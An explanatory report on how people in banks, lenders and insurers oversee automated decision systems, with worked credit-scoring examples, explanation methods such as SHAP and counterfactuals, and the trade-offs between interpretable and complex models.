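# Human oversight of automated decisions in financial firms: what overseers must understand to know when to intervene

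## What does it mean to oversee an automated decision in a financial firm?

Banks, insurers, lenders and trading firms use software to make or guide decisions about who gets credit, which payments go through, what an insurance policy costs and which orders reach the market. An automated decision system is software that makes such decisions, or recommends ones that people usually follow, together with its data feeds, cut-offs and business rules. People inside the firm are responsible for overseeing it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines oversight as requiring at least one person to monitor the system's operation, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene.

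The definition should cover recommendations because a loan officer who signs whatever the software proposes gives the applicant the same answer the software would have given alone. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises firms to supervise the system as though it operated autonomously. The definition also covers software that does not use machine learning, in which a program derives a model from data. For example, a fixed rule that holds every payment above £10,000 automates a decision.

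### From a loan application to a decision

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a day. One applicant asks to borrow £5,000 over three years. The lender's system first gathers the application form, the applicant's record at a credit reference agency and several months of bank transactions, from which software estimates the applicant's income. Lenders used to take income figures from documents that applicants supplied. *AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021) explains that lenders can now use transaction data to check or replace those documents.

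A model then turns the data into a score, here an estimated 6.5% probability of default. Among 1,000 applicants with that score, the lender expects about 65 to default. The lender compares the score with a cut-off and declines anyone at 8% or more. The cut-off is the default probability at which the lender expects to break even. Suppose a repaid loan earns £400 and a defaulted one loses £4,600. At default probability *p*, the expected profit is 400(1 − *p*) − 4,600*p*, which is zero when *p* = 400/5,000, or 8%. If the lender's borrowing costs rose and a repaid loan earned only £300, the break-even point would fall to about 6.1%. A lender that lowered its cut-off to match would decline this applicant, even though the data and the model had not changed.

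The system applies the lender's business rules last. Under one rule, it sends an application to a person if the income on the form differs from the software's estimate by more than a quarter. The applicant wrote £2,600 a month and the software estimated £2,450, so the system approves the loan.

Suppose the transaction feed misses one of the applicant's two bank accounts. Estimated income falls to £1,700, the score rises to 9%, and only the rule about mismatched incomes prevents an automatic refusal. The model has worked as designed, so someone who supervised only the model, and not the feed or the rules, would find nothing wrong.

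Other uses follow much the same sequence. In fraud detection, a model scores each payment by how closely it resembles past fraud, and the system blocks those above a cut-off, often while the customer is waiting at the till. Sanctions screening compares the names of payer and payee with official lists and holds close matches until an analyst clears them. In insurance pricing, a model sets the premium and may use readings from a sensor in the customer's car. A trading system forecasts prices and sends orders, within limits on size and loss. These uses differ most in how soon a mistake shows. A malfunctioning trading system can lose money within seconds, while a lender may never discover that it wrongly refused someone, because an applicant without a loan leaves no repayment record.

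### Who oversees, and what they can do

An overseer is anyone inside the firm whose job is to supervise such a system. Case reviewers handle single applications or alerts. The model's business owner runs the product that depends on it and answers for the results. Validators who had no part in building the model test it before launch and periodically afterwards. Compliance officers check its decisions against the law and the firm's own policies. Internal auditors check that the others are doing their jobs, and a senior manager has overall accountability. Titles and duties vary between firms.

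Firms often spread the accountability as well. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 72% held executives accountable for it, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% business users. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, which makes it more important to decide in advance who may stop a system.

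People can oversee automated decisions in different ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision, or each one the system refers, before it takes effect, as when a sanctions analyst releases a held payment. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches, perhaps through a screen of approval rates and average scores, and can stop or correct it. Ostmann and Dorobantu place both on a continuum of human involvement. In periodic review, people examine a batch of past decisions and their outcomes every month or year.

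High volumes discourage firms from approving every decision by hand. At ten minutes each, the lender's 10,000 applications would fill the working day of about 240 reviewers. If the system referred only 300 applications, seven or eight reviewers would be enough. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), describes "traditional manual oversight" as a poor fit for AI in finance, partly because errors become harder to detect as automation grows. This account of the report comes from a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *An eye on AI in financial services*.

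The EDPS considers real-time supervision the most consequential kind, since a person can still act before the output takes effect. This is truer of payments than of loans. Borrowers default months after the decision, and a reviewer who reads one application at a time cannot see that people scored at a 6% risk of default now default at a rate of 10%. Detecting this requires comparing many past scores with their outcomes, so a lender needs periodic review however carefully it handles single cases.

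An intervention is any human action that changes what the system does. The smallest is an override, which replaces the output in a single case, as when a reviewer approves an applicant the system had declined. Changing the cut-off affects everyone who scores near it. If 400 of the day's applicants score between 7% and 8%, lowering the cut-off from 8% to 7% turns away up to 400 people whom the system would have approved the day before. A pause stops the system while staff find out what is wrong, and applications pile up unless the firm has a fallback, such as an older model or manual review of small loans only. The problems with pausing are most obvious in trading, where it halts new orders but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought. Withdrawal takes the system out of use permanently.

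| Overseer | What usually reaches them | Interventions usually open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | Single referred cases | Override; report of a suspicious pattern |
| Business owner | Approval rates, losses, complaints | Changed cut-off or rule; pause; fallback process |
| Independent validator | Test results, past scores and outcomes | Limits on use; demand for a new model; advice to withdraw |
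| Compliance officer | Samples of decisions, complaints, changes in the law | Demand for a changed rule or input; request for a pause |
| Internal auditor | Records of how the others did their work | Report to the board, with no direct control of the system |
| Senior manager | Summaries and escalated problems | Pause; withdrawal; more staff or money for oversight |

The person who first notices a fault may lack the power to correct it. EDPS gives an example from outside finance. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and its External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even staff with the authority to override a recommendation sometimes hold back for fear that the system will prove right.

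### The claim that overseers need to know the system's logic

Knowing when to stop a system is harder than stopping it, which anyone with the authority can do without knowing how the system works. Ostmann and Dorobantu connect knowing when to stop a system to understanding what they call system logic: which inputs the system uses, how it turns them into outputs, and under what conditions it gives a particular output. They wrote their report at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, on commission from the FCA. They write that people in charge of oversight arrangements may need to understand system logic to determine what kind of oversight the system requires and to "anticipate situations that call for intervention".

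The invented lender chooses the kind of oversight mostly before launch. A business owner who knows that the model relies on income estimated from bank transactions has a reason to refer applicants with several accounts to a person. The lender also has to anticipate trouble for as long as the system runs. If a large bank announces a new format for its transaction data, a business owner who knows how the model estimates income can expect wrong scores on the day of the change and have the fallback process ready.

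Ostmann and Dorobantu make the claim in one sentence, in a list of reasons why information about a system's logic is useful. They offer no experiment or case in which overseers who understood a system did better than those who did not. The lender example makes the claim plausible, but something other than understanding could explain when overseers intervene. An overseer who knows nothing about the model could still see approvals fall by half overnight and order a pause. Another might know the model thoroughly and fail to act because the referrals arrive too fast, or because nobody gave them the authority.

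The sentence also concerns the people who run oversight arrangements, who don't always review cases themselves. The paper gives users of a system a more modest reason to know its inputs, which is to avoid counting the same fact twice. If a reviewer marks an applicant down for a missed payment without knowing that the model has already done so, the applicant is penalised twice.

Elsewhere, the report says that competent users should understand more than a system's logic. They should also understand its purpose, design, underlying data, performance and uncertainties, and how the firm has deployed it. Much of this is process information, which covers how people built, tested, deployed and monitored the system. The report warns that without a thorough understanding, people may trust the outputs too much or too little.

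### How much firms automate, and how well they say they understand it

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions alone while people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all uses. These percentages are shares of uses, not decisions, so a tool that sorts internal documents counts as much as a model that scores every loan applicant. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality, which is a use's impact on the business and its customers.

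The two authorities published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A group of 105 firms also answered detailed questions about agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out several steps and take actions with limited human direction. Of these firms, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expected to in the coming year.

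In 2024, 34% of firms claimed a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used and 46% claimed only a partial one, largely because some of their models came from third parties. In 2026, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it of third-party systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Third-party AI made up 53% of high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024.

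All of these answers are self-reported, and the survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* points out. A firm may also count as having deep knowledge of a model because its developers do, even if the reviewer who handles referrals and the senior manager accountable for losses know very little about it. The answers about routine supervision are more concrete and less reassuring. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reviewed their systems periodically.

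## What does it mean to know a system's logic?

When a firm reports deep knowledge of a model, it could mean that its staff can list the model's inputs, or that they can predict its answer for any applicant. The three parts of system logic distinguish these kinds of knowledge. Ostmann and Dorobantu illustrate them with a credit score equal to 200 plus half the applicant's weekly income in pounds. The only input is income, the relation of input to output is that each extra pound adds half a point, and the condition for a score of 600 is an income of £800 a week.

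### A scorecard with two inputs

The example lender's model can be almost as simple. Suppose it is a scorecard, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the applicant:

log-odds of default = −2.0 − 0.0005 × monthly income in pounds + 0.02 × percentage of credit limit used

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds suit a weighted sum because both can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ).

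A reviewer can learn what the score leaves out just by reading the short list of inputs. If an applicant mentions that she lost her job last week, the score cannot reflect it, because the income figure comes from past bank transactions.

The coefficients show how the inputs relate to the output. An extra £100 of monthly income lowers the odds of default by about 5%, and using ten more percentage points of the credit limit raises them by about 22%. An applicant who uses ten points more of her limit therefore needs about £400 more monthly income to get the same score.

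Someone who knows the formula and the cut-off can work out the conditions for a given output. An applicant with £2,000 a month who uses 40% of her limit has log-odds of −2.0 − 1.0 + 0.8 = −2.2, or a default probability of about 10.0%. The lender declines her because this is above the 8% cut-off, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.44. She would pass with an income a little over £2,484, or with credit use a little under 27.9%. An income of £2,250 with credit use of 34% would also be enough.

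Now suppose the feed from the credit reference agency breaks, and the lender's software records missing credit use as 0. The same applicant's log-odds fall to −3.0, her estimated default probability drops to about 4.7%, and the system approves her. The lender earns £400 from a repaid loan and loses £4,600 on a defaulted one, so it would expect a profit of about £160 based on her score, but a loss of about £100 based on her actual risk.

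A business owner who knows how the software handles missing data can foresee this failure before a data feed breaks. Credit use has a positive coefficient, so replacing a missing figure with 0 can only make applicants look safer, and approvals will rise. The obvious precaution is to refer anyone whose credit-use figure is missing. Someone who had studied only the formula would not think of this precaution, because the rule for missing values is in the software that prepares the data.

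The same problem occurs in real credit data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses a public dataset on home-equity credit lines in which −7 and −8 are special codes. The paper's model treated these codes as ordinary values. If the example lender's software entered −8 in the scorecard as the percentage of credit used, the applicant would score about 4.1%, which is safer than someone who had borrowed nothing.

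### What complexity hides

Lenders often replace scorecards with gradient boosting models such as XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Staff can still list such a model's inputs, but nobody can work out the other two parts of its logic by reading several hundred trees.

A system's logic is hard to know partly because one input's effect can depend on the value of another. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit market, a short credit history raised the risk of applicants who used less than about 18% of their credit limit and lowered the risk of those who used more. The researchers designed this pattern, so it is not evidence about real borrowers. But it shows why an overseer's rule of thumb, such as "a short history means more risk", can fail for a large share of applicants when the model has no single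 coefficient for credit history.

Ostmann and Dorobantu distinguish two causes of opacity. One is that the reader lacks the training to understand the model. The scorecard above is opaque in this way to a reviewer who has never used a logarithm, and the lender can fix that with a table of points or an hour's teaching. The other is that the model is so complex that even experts cannot trace how its inputs produce its output. Neither training reviewers nor hiring more data scientists solves that problem.

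A readable formula can also contain an input that staff can't explain, such as the example lender's income estimate. They may know exactly how much weight the scorecard gives to income without knowing why other software estimated one applicant's income at £1,700.

### Explaining a model from outside

People who cannot read a model can still experiment on it by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. Explanation methods mostly work this way, so they don't require access to the code.

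A counterfactual explanation, such as the income of just over £2,484, states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Algebra is enough to find one for a scorecard, but for a complex model, software has to search through altered applications until the decision changes. Ostmann and Dorobantu consider explanation methods reliable for finding such changes, but say the methods often give an uncertain or incomplete picture of how inputs become outputs. Staff can check a counterfactual by running the altered application through the model.

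A correct counterfactual may still be strange. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a model trained on a well-known German credit dataset that rejected one applicant but would have accepted the same person if the requested loan had been only 38 larger. This is useless as advice to the applicant but valuable to an overseer, because it exposes a region where the model treats more borrowing as safer.

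Shapley values answer a different question, namely how much each input contributed to the gap between this applicant's score and a reference score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. SHAP, the best-known family of explanation software in credit, estimates them for models. For input *i* out of *d* inputs, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

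Here S is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum runs over every such set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the others take the reference values. The formula gives the average change in the output when *i* switches from its reference value to the applicant's, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time.

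Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways. In this example, the reference is an approved applicant with an income of £2,600 and credit use of 30%.

| Income | Credit use | Default probability |
|---|---|---|
| £2,600 (reference) | 30% (reference) | 6.3% |
| £2,000 (applicant) | 30% (reference) | 8.3% |
| £2,600 (reference) | 40% (applicant) | 7.6% |
| £2,000 (applicant) | 40% (applicant) | 10.0% |

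Income adds 2.0 percentage points if it switches first (8.3 − 6.3) and 2.4 if it switches second (10.0 − 7.6). Its Shapley value is the average, 2.2 points. Credit use adds 1.3 or 1.7 points, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The two values add up to the whole gap of 3.7 points, and income, which has the larger value, is the leading reason for the refusal.

### How reliable the explanations are

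The answer depends on whom the applicant is compared with. For the same applicant and the same model, if the comparison is with someone who was approved on £2,100 a month and credit use of 10%, credit use accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gap.

This choice matters in more realistic models too. Sudjianto and Burakov explained simulated refusals by comparing each declined applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 most similar to the applicant, rather than 50 at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. In one case, which they picked because the change was unusually large, the applicant had a recent serious missed payment and used 53% of her limit. When she was compared with the random group, missed payments explained the whole gap and card debt none of it. Most of the similar applicants also had bad payment records but used only 27% of their limits on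 average, so card debt became the leading reason.

Because the researchers had built the simulated market, they knew the true risk formula and could explain it in the same way as the fitted model. With the comparison group held fixed, the leading reason was the same in both explanations for 93% of applicants. In this experiment, the choice of comparison group affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

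SHAP's explanations also vary by chance. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations to evaluate, and SHAP usually averages over many reference records, so the software takes samples to save time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same models and the same people, drawing 100 new reference records each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. An improved sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. Rankings were much more stable on a small German credit dataset, where the same input usually ranked first in about 96% of runs.

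More reference records should help, but the computation is already slow. In one configuration, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases, slightly fewer than the example lender receives in a day. Replacing random records with a compressed summary of the data made repeated runs agree more closely, but it often produced a different top three from the full data. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove that an explanation is right.

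Retraining a model can change the reasons given for its predictions even when it barely changes the predictions. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, varying only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, but SHAP ranked some variables more consistently than others, depending on their importance. A lender that retrains its model every quarter could therefore see some reasons change rank even if its borrowers had not changed.

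An explanation of one person's score also may not apply to a similar person. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which age raises some people's scores and lowers the scores of others who are the same age or close to it. Reviewers who generalise from the last few explanations they read may misunderstand the model.

When inputs are related, the software can create impossible records by mixing one person's values with another's. Suppose an applicant owes £2,000 on a £5,000 limit, so their credit use is 40%. If the software substitutes someone else's credit use of 10% but keeps the balance and limit, no applicant could have the resulting record. The model was not trained on such records, so its output may mean little. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this problem by swapping balance, limit and credit use together as a block. The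 result is less specific, because the block's contribution does not show whether the balance is too large or the limit too small.

Duplicated information can also mislead. If two fields record the same missed payment, removing either one loses no information, because the other still contains it. Someone who tested the fields one at a time could conclude that missed payments were irrelevant.

Different methods also give different results. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. In tests on German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six of its ten most important inputs with the SHAP methods.

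Measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model may not settle such disagreements. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an explanation's accuracy depends on what it claims, and that a list of important inputs can be read in several ways. It might mean that these inputs were enough to produce the refusal, or that the applicant would have passed without them.

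US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give neither the applicant nor a reviewer a reason to check it.

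Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two faults triggers the same penalty, and an applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The method would then attribute the penalty to neither fault.

Overseers can reduce some of these problems by fixing the comparison group in advance, repeating the calculation and swapping related inputs together. They still have to decide what they want to find out. For example, a reviewer looking for a data error needs to know which single correction would reverse the decision, and a counterfactual search is better for this than a ranking. Whether explanations improve human judgement is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

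### The case for models people can read

If explanations are this fragile, a firm could instead use models that don't need them. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that firms and public bodies should use models whose form people can interpret directly. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the overseer does not know which. When something goes wrong, staff have to troubleshoot both the original model and the one that explains it.

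This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. It is weaker against a Shapley value computed in full, which is an exact answer to a narrow question, though people may mistake it for the answer to a broader one.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She writes that with structured data and meaningful variables, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data properly. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and correcting those mistakes improved performance much more.

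Her point about data entry also applies to lending. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. With the example lender's two inputs, about 2% would.

Complex models do sometimes predict better. Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combining many models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites work in which XGBoost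 and random forests, which also combine many trees, consistently beat the alternatives.

Kanziga and colleagues found a similar advantage on a standard dataset of Taiwanese credit card defaults. Logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards, reached an AUC of about 0.72, and XGBoost reached about 0.775. Given 100 pairs, each with one defaulter and one non-defaulter, XGBoost would rank five or six more pairs correctly than logistic regression. The logistic regression used the industry's standard data preparation, so a poorly built baseline does not obviously explain the gap.

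One proposed compromise uses a scorecard to make the basic prediction and boosted trees to correct it. This hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, with an AUC of 0.776. It also measures how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard. Only 6.3% of cases were what the researchers call fully interpretable, meaning that the scorecard supplies at least 90% of the prediction. For most borrowers, an overseer who read only the scorecard would miss a substantial part of the calculation.

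The hybrid can also rely on its opaque part more for some groups than for others. When it was used to predict who had a bank account in East African survey data, it relied heavily on the trees more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18 percentage points, and more often for people with primary education or less than for those with more schooling, by 32 points. A lender with this pattern would have the most difficulty explaining its decisions about the customers with the fewest alternatives.

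Another option is the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together. Staff can plot each curve and see exactly how much that input contributes to a prediction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost. If so, comparing complex models only with logistic regression exaggerates how much accuracy a lender must give up for a model that staff can understand, because some of the advantage of complex models comes from curved relationships that people can still read.

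Rudin is right that the trade-off is not inevitable, but the Taiwanese results show that it can exist for a particular model and dataset. A lender can check whether it faces one by building a good interpretable model and measuring the difference in accuracy on its own applicants. Even if the interpretable model is less accurate, Ostmann and Dorobantu suggest that it may be worth using so that developers and others can interpret the system directly.

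### Models whose code the vendor withholds

Vendors may treat even a simple model's code as a trade secret, which hides its logic from the people who supervise it. Rudin counts any proprietary model as a black box, whatever its complexity. She says vendors have little reason to change, since a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could write the formula on a card. In her example, a rule list based only on age and past offences predicts reoffending as accurately as the proprietary COMPAS model.

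Customers can learn a good deal about a system by testing it. Suppose a vendor supplied the example lender's scorecard as a service that returns only a probability. If the staff knew that the scorecard was a weighted sum in log-odds, they could work out its weights and constant from three invented applicants. An applicant with an income of £2,000 and 40% credit use scores 10.0%. Raising income to £3,000 gives 6.3%, a fall of 0.5 in log-odds, so the weight on each pound is −0.0005. Keeping income at £2,000 and raising credit use to 50% gives 11.9%, a rise of 0.2, so the weight on each percentage point is 0.02. Subtracting the weighted inputs from the first applicant's log-odds then gives the constant, −2.0.

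In practice the staff would not know the form of the model, and they would find only what they thought to test. They would not learn how it treats missing credit use until somebody submitted an application with that field blank. The vendor could also update the model the next day and make the results obsolete. Staff can learn even less from testing about how the vendor chose its training data or checked the data's quality. The lender has to obtain that information by contract, ideally before it signs. Ostmann and Dorobantu mention not using the system as an option for firms that cannot get adequate access.

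### Why a readable model can still be wrong

The example lender's staff could memorize the scorecard and still miss that its estimates no longer matched actual defaults. The formula shows only what the system computes, and it stays the same when the estimates become inaccurate. Overseers therefore also need process information.

The history of the training data is a good example, because a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier approval policy had accepted 69% of applicants, who defaulted at a rate of 3.3%, compared with 8.7% for all applicants. The researchers estimated how much an applicant's card debt added to what the rest of the record showed about risk. When they used data on accepted borrowers only, the typical error was 0.40 in log-odds, twice the error with data on all applicants. Accepted borrowers differed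 from applicants as a whole, and they also provided fewer records and fewer defaults to learn from. Nobody could detect the problem by reading the finished model, but a validator who knew where the data came from would know to look for it.

Ostmann and Dorobantu organise process information in a grid, with nine phases of a system's life on one side and four levels of detail on the other. The phases are the business case, requirements, data, building, validation, integration, operation, monitoring, and updating or retirement. For the data phase at the example lender, the substantive level covers what the training records contain, and the procedural level covers how staff collected and checked them. The governance level covers who was responsible for the checks, and the last level covers whether the work followed any recognised standard.

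Process information cannot replace knowledge of the system's logic either. A validation report might show that the scorecard was accurate across 100,000 past applications, but if all of them had complete records, the report would not show what the system does when credit use is missing.

### Which overseer needs what

Few people in a firm need all of this information. In an early account of their joint project, the FCA and the Turing Institute proposed a "transparency matrix", a table that matches types of information to the people who might need them. They advised firms to fill one in for each use of AI, because needs vary with the role, the purpose and the system, but they did not prescribe the entries. The table below adapts the matrix to the example lender and includes the lender's rules for missing data under information about inputs.

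| Overseer | Inputs | Relation of inputs to output | Conditions for an output | Process information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | Facts the score already counts, and facts it omits | Direction and rough size of each effect | Corrections that would reverse this decision | Kinds of applicant for whom the model is unreliable |
| Business owner | Source of each input; treatment of missing values | Size of each effect, including combined effects | Changes in data or cut-off that would shift many decisions | Approval and loss figures; planned changes to feeds |
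| Independent validator | Every field and every step of data preparation | Full formula or code, or extensive test access | Results for extreme, missing and unusual values | Training data, test results, outcomes at each score level |
| Compliance officer | Inputs that could stand in for protected characteristics | Whether the reasons given to applicants match the model | Changes that would turn a refusal into an approval | How staff choose the reference group; complaints |
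| Internal auditor | Whether the documented list matches the live system | Whether validators had enough access to judge it | Evidence that staff ran the tests they reported | Who approved the model, its changes and any exceptions |
| Senior manager | Main data sources and dependence on vendors | A plain account of what drives decisions | Events that could make many decisions wrong at once | Unresolved validation findings; who can stop the system |

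## How does that knowledge decide what kind of oversight a system needs?

Ostmann and Dorobantu tie the choice of oversight to system logic, but they also write that process information, including a system's intended purpose and measured performance, can be crucial to that choice. Some of the facts that settle the choice are simpler than either, and staff can learn them without opening the model. They include how fast a system acts, how many decisions it makes and whether anyone can undo those decisions.

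### Matching oversight to the system

If a system can act much faster than a person can react, the firm can't rely on someone watching it to stop a fault in time. Suppose a fault makes a trading system buy the same share 50 times a second, spending £2,000 each time. The person watching needs 20 seconds to notice the fault, decide that it is real and press stop. By then the system has bought £2 million of the share. An automatic limit of £100,000 on the firm's holding of any one share would have stopped it after one second. The person's main work is then to set the limit beforehand and decide when trading may resume.

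High volume also forces firms to let some decisions through without human review. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how far to automate office and scientific work. It considers several ways for people and AI to share a much larger workload, all of which leave some cases to run with no person involved.

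Approval in advance is most justified when a single decision can do great harm that the firm cannot undo. An insurer can refund a customer it overcharged, but a bank may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Firms can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse. If the example lender waits a day before paying out its largest loans, a reviewer has time to cancel a mistaken approval.

Some errors appear late, so periodic review can find them only after a delay. If the lender approves 6,000 loans a day and defaults take six months to appear, it will have made about 1.1 million loans before defaults show that the scores are wrong. In the meantime, the lender can look for earlier signs, such as missed first payments or a sudden change in applicants' estimated incomes.

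The kind of oversight needed also depends on whether the errors share a cause. Suppose one bank's faulty transaction feed produces 150 wrong decisions a day. Reviewers who saw all 150 and caught 60% would correct 90, and would face the same task the next day. Repairing the feed, or referring that bank's customers until it was repaired, would deal with all 150. But staff can trace the errors to the feed only if they know that the score depends on it, so choosing the right oversight in this case requires some knowledge of the system's logic.

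Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the model, the task or the organisation to prevent later harm. Reviewers can connect the two by reporting patterns they have no power to fix.

Some models also retrain automatically on new data, so test results from January may be a poor guide to the model in use in March. A firm can require a person to approve each new version and keep the previous one ready to restore, even if nobody approves individual decisions.

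Finally, a reviewer needs information that the model's inputs don't include. For example, a reviewer who telephones an applicant may learn that she has just lost her job. If reviewers see only the fields that the score already uses, and weigh them less consistently, they will mostly add noise. A firm has to know the model's inputs to tell whether its reviewers have any additional information. Irons and colleagues recommend keeping people involved where a task depends on experience that nobody has written down.

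Their criteria can conflict. More complex tasks are less suited to full automation, but people also find AI errors in them harder to identify and correct. The researchers tried the criteria on three scientific tasks, including genome annotation, so a financial firm should treat them as points to consider.

The table applies these considerations to the five uses of automated decisions introduced at the start.

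| Use | Time for a person to act | When errors show | What a person can add | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | Hours or days, if the payout waits | Months later for bad loans; rarely for wrong refusals | New facts from the applicant; corrected data | Referral of selected cases; periodic review of outcomes |
| Card fraud detection | None before the payment | Quickly for a blocked customer; later for a missed fraud | The customer's confirmation | Automatic blocking; a person on the loop; a fast way to unblock cards |
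| Sanctions screening | Hours, while the bank holds the payment | Soon for a wrong hold; perhaps never for a missed match | Identity documents; knowledge of foreign names | A person in the loop for every match; periodic tests with listed names |
| Insurance pricing | Days or weeks | Months later, as claims arrive | Reasons for unusual price changes | Approval of each new version; periodic review of prices |
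| Trading | Seconds or less | Almost at once | News that explains a market move | Automatic limits; a person on the loop who decides on restarts |

Most of these uses need a combination of forms of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering them according to what is at stake, so that a person approves decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and the rest are monitored.

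### When more review makes decisions worse

Approving every decision by hand can increase the number of errors, even though it looks like the most cautious option. Suppose 200 of the example lender's 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, meaning the lender would reverse them under its own policy if it had complete and correct data. A sound approval at a 6% risk does not become wrong because the borrower later defaults.

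Suppose also that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions they see and reverse 5% of the correct ones. They spend six minutes on each case, enough for a quick check. The lender could have them review every case, or only 500 borderline cases that contain 60 of the errors.

| | No review | All 10,000 cases | 500 borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 120 | 36 |
| New errors created | 0 | 490 | 22 |
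| Wrong decisions remaining | 200 | 570 | 186 |
| Hours of review a day | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |

Reviewing every decision nearly triples the number of wrong ones, because there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one and even a low rate of mistaken reversals outweighs the corrections. If reviewers catch a share *c* of errors and mistakenly reverse a share *f* of correct decisions, review reduces errors only when the proportion of wrong decisions among the reviewed cases exceeds *f*/(*c* + *f*). Here that threshold is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. The lender's borderline decisions are above it, at 12% wrong, but its decisions as a whole are below it, at 2%. In 500 cases chosen at random, reviewers would correct about 6 errors and create about 25, so the benefit of review depends on a referral rule that finds cases the model is likely to get wrong.

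The calculation counts all errors equally. If an uncorrected error does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken reversal, reviewing every decision does less harm than reviewing none, before counting the reviewers' wages. That may be the case in sanctions screening, where a bank would much rather delay an innocent payment than release a forbidden one.

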